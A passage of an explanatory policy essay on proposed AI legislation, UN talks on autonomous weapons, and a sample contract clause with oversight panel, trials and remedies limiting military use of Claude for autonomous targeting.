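A law can bind every company at once, and no company can rewrite it alone. Amodei's November proposals for legislation would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. They would also let the government block risky training and would require a company to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic has already adopted a 14-day wait, according to Landymore's *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (2026).

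A 60-day wait is easy to check, but it ends on schedule whatever the tests have found. It therefore mainly gives evaluators time to work and the government time to decide whether to step in. Somebody also has to define "much stronger", which brings back the argument over perplexity.

Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, wrote that the proposals had met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic". According to *AI leaders beg*, an Axios article from December, President Trump's adviser David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", which means that a regulator has come to serve the companies it regulates, for example by imposing costs that only large companies can afford.

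This charge has some merit, since a company with Anthropic's revenue can pay for audits much more easily than a start-up can. But a wait that applies only to much stronger models would restrain the leading companies first, including Anthropic. Both effects depend on which companies a law would cover, so the charge would be easier to judge once there was a bill. A company may also be right that a rule is needed even if it benefits from that rule.

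These proposals concern how companies build AI. On weapons, the most relevant measure in Congress is the Senate committee's version of the annual defense bill, which would put the department's existing review of autonomous weapons into law. That would be a kind of readiness condition, because a weapon that needs the review could not enter service without passing it. But the bill would keep the vague standard of "appropriate" human judgment. If Congress does not finish the bill before its term ends in early January, the next Congress will have to start again. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Democrats will control both houses of that Congress.

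International rules are further away. After 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed on 21 November 2026 to start developing rules for autonomous weapons. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reported that experts have two years to draft a text and that governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

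The reported decision only starts the drafting, so it contains no readiness condition, but the eventual text might. For example, if it banned weapons that cannot reliably tell soldiers from civilians, a weapon could become legal once it could reliably tell them apart. But these talks work by consensus, so a single government can delay the rules, and until they are adopted, countries can use any weapons existing law allows. The whaling ban had the opposite default, since a minority could keep the limit in place.

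### A sample clause

The table combines several of these repairs in a contract between Anthropic and the department. The numbers are only examples. Thirty thousand trials without a failure would show, with 95 percent confidence, that fewer than 1 in 10,000 attacks go wrong under the same conditions.

| Term | Sample wording |
|---|---|
| Use refused | The department will not let the model select and attack a target unless a person has decided on that attack. |
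| Test | The limit may end for one weapon, one setting and one version of the model after 30,000 trials without an attack on a wrong target. The panel will choose the trials after the company has fixed the version. |
| Oversight | Before the limit ends, a law must name officers outside the weapon's chain of command who can stop its attacks. They must have done so in an unannounced exercise. |
| Decider | The company and the department will each choose one member of a panel, and the National Academy of Sciences will choose the chair. The limit ends only if the chair and at least one other member agree. |
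| Default | The limit stays until the panel rules. The panel must rule within 180 days of receiving the results and give written reasons. |
| Changes | Stricter terms take effect at once. Looser terms need the chair's consent and take effect after a year. |
| Remedy | If the company breaks the limit, it loses a $200 million deposit to a fund for people whom the weapon injures. If the department breaks it, the panel will decide what targeting work the model may still do. The fund may sue, and the parties may not remove that right. |

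The chair has a vote in case both parties want the sale. Even if they agreed that Claude was ready, they could not end the limit without the vote of the chair, whom neither of them chose.

The clause still leaves much to argue about. An officer who approves a target after 20 seconds has arguably "decided on that attack". The contract could require a minimum of two minutes, but the officer might spend them looking only at the software's recommendation. The trials could also miss tactics that an enemy adopts later, and the panel would have to repeat them for each new version of Claude.

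The figure of 1 in 10,000 is a political choice, and it does not limit how often the weapon attacks. Congress could limit total harm instead, but someone would have to count the dead accurately during a war.

The panel would have to rely on the department's own records to catch it breaking the terms. The panel could ask for a log of every attack and who approved it, but the department would run the network that holds the log. Congress could also pass a law setting the clause aside, though the government might then owe damages, or the president could try to use the Defense Production Act to demand the model without restrictions.

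The department would probably refuse to sign in any case. In a June memorandum, Trump told agencies to make sure no company can "prevent use of" an AI system the military depends on, and officials might object just as much to a panel with that power. The department can also buy from OpenAI or Google on easier terms.

Anthropic could adopt its own half of the clause without the department by naming an outside chair, making the deposit and promising not to sell Claude for autonomous weapons until the panel agreed. But the panel would have no access to the weapon or to the military's records, so it could not run realistic trials. Unless the department later cooperated, the limit would in practice be permanent.
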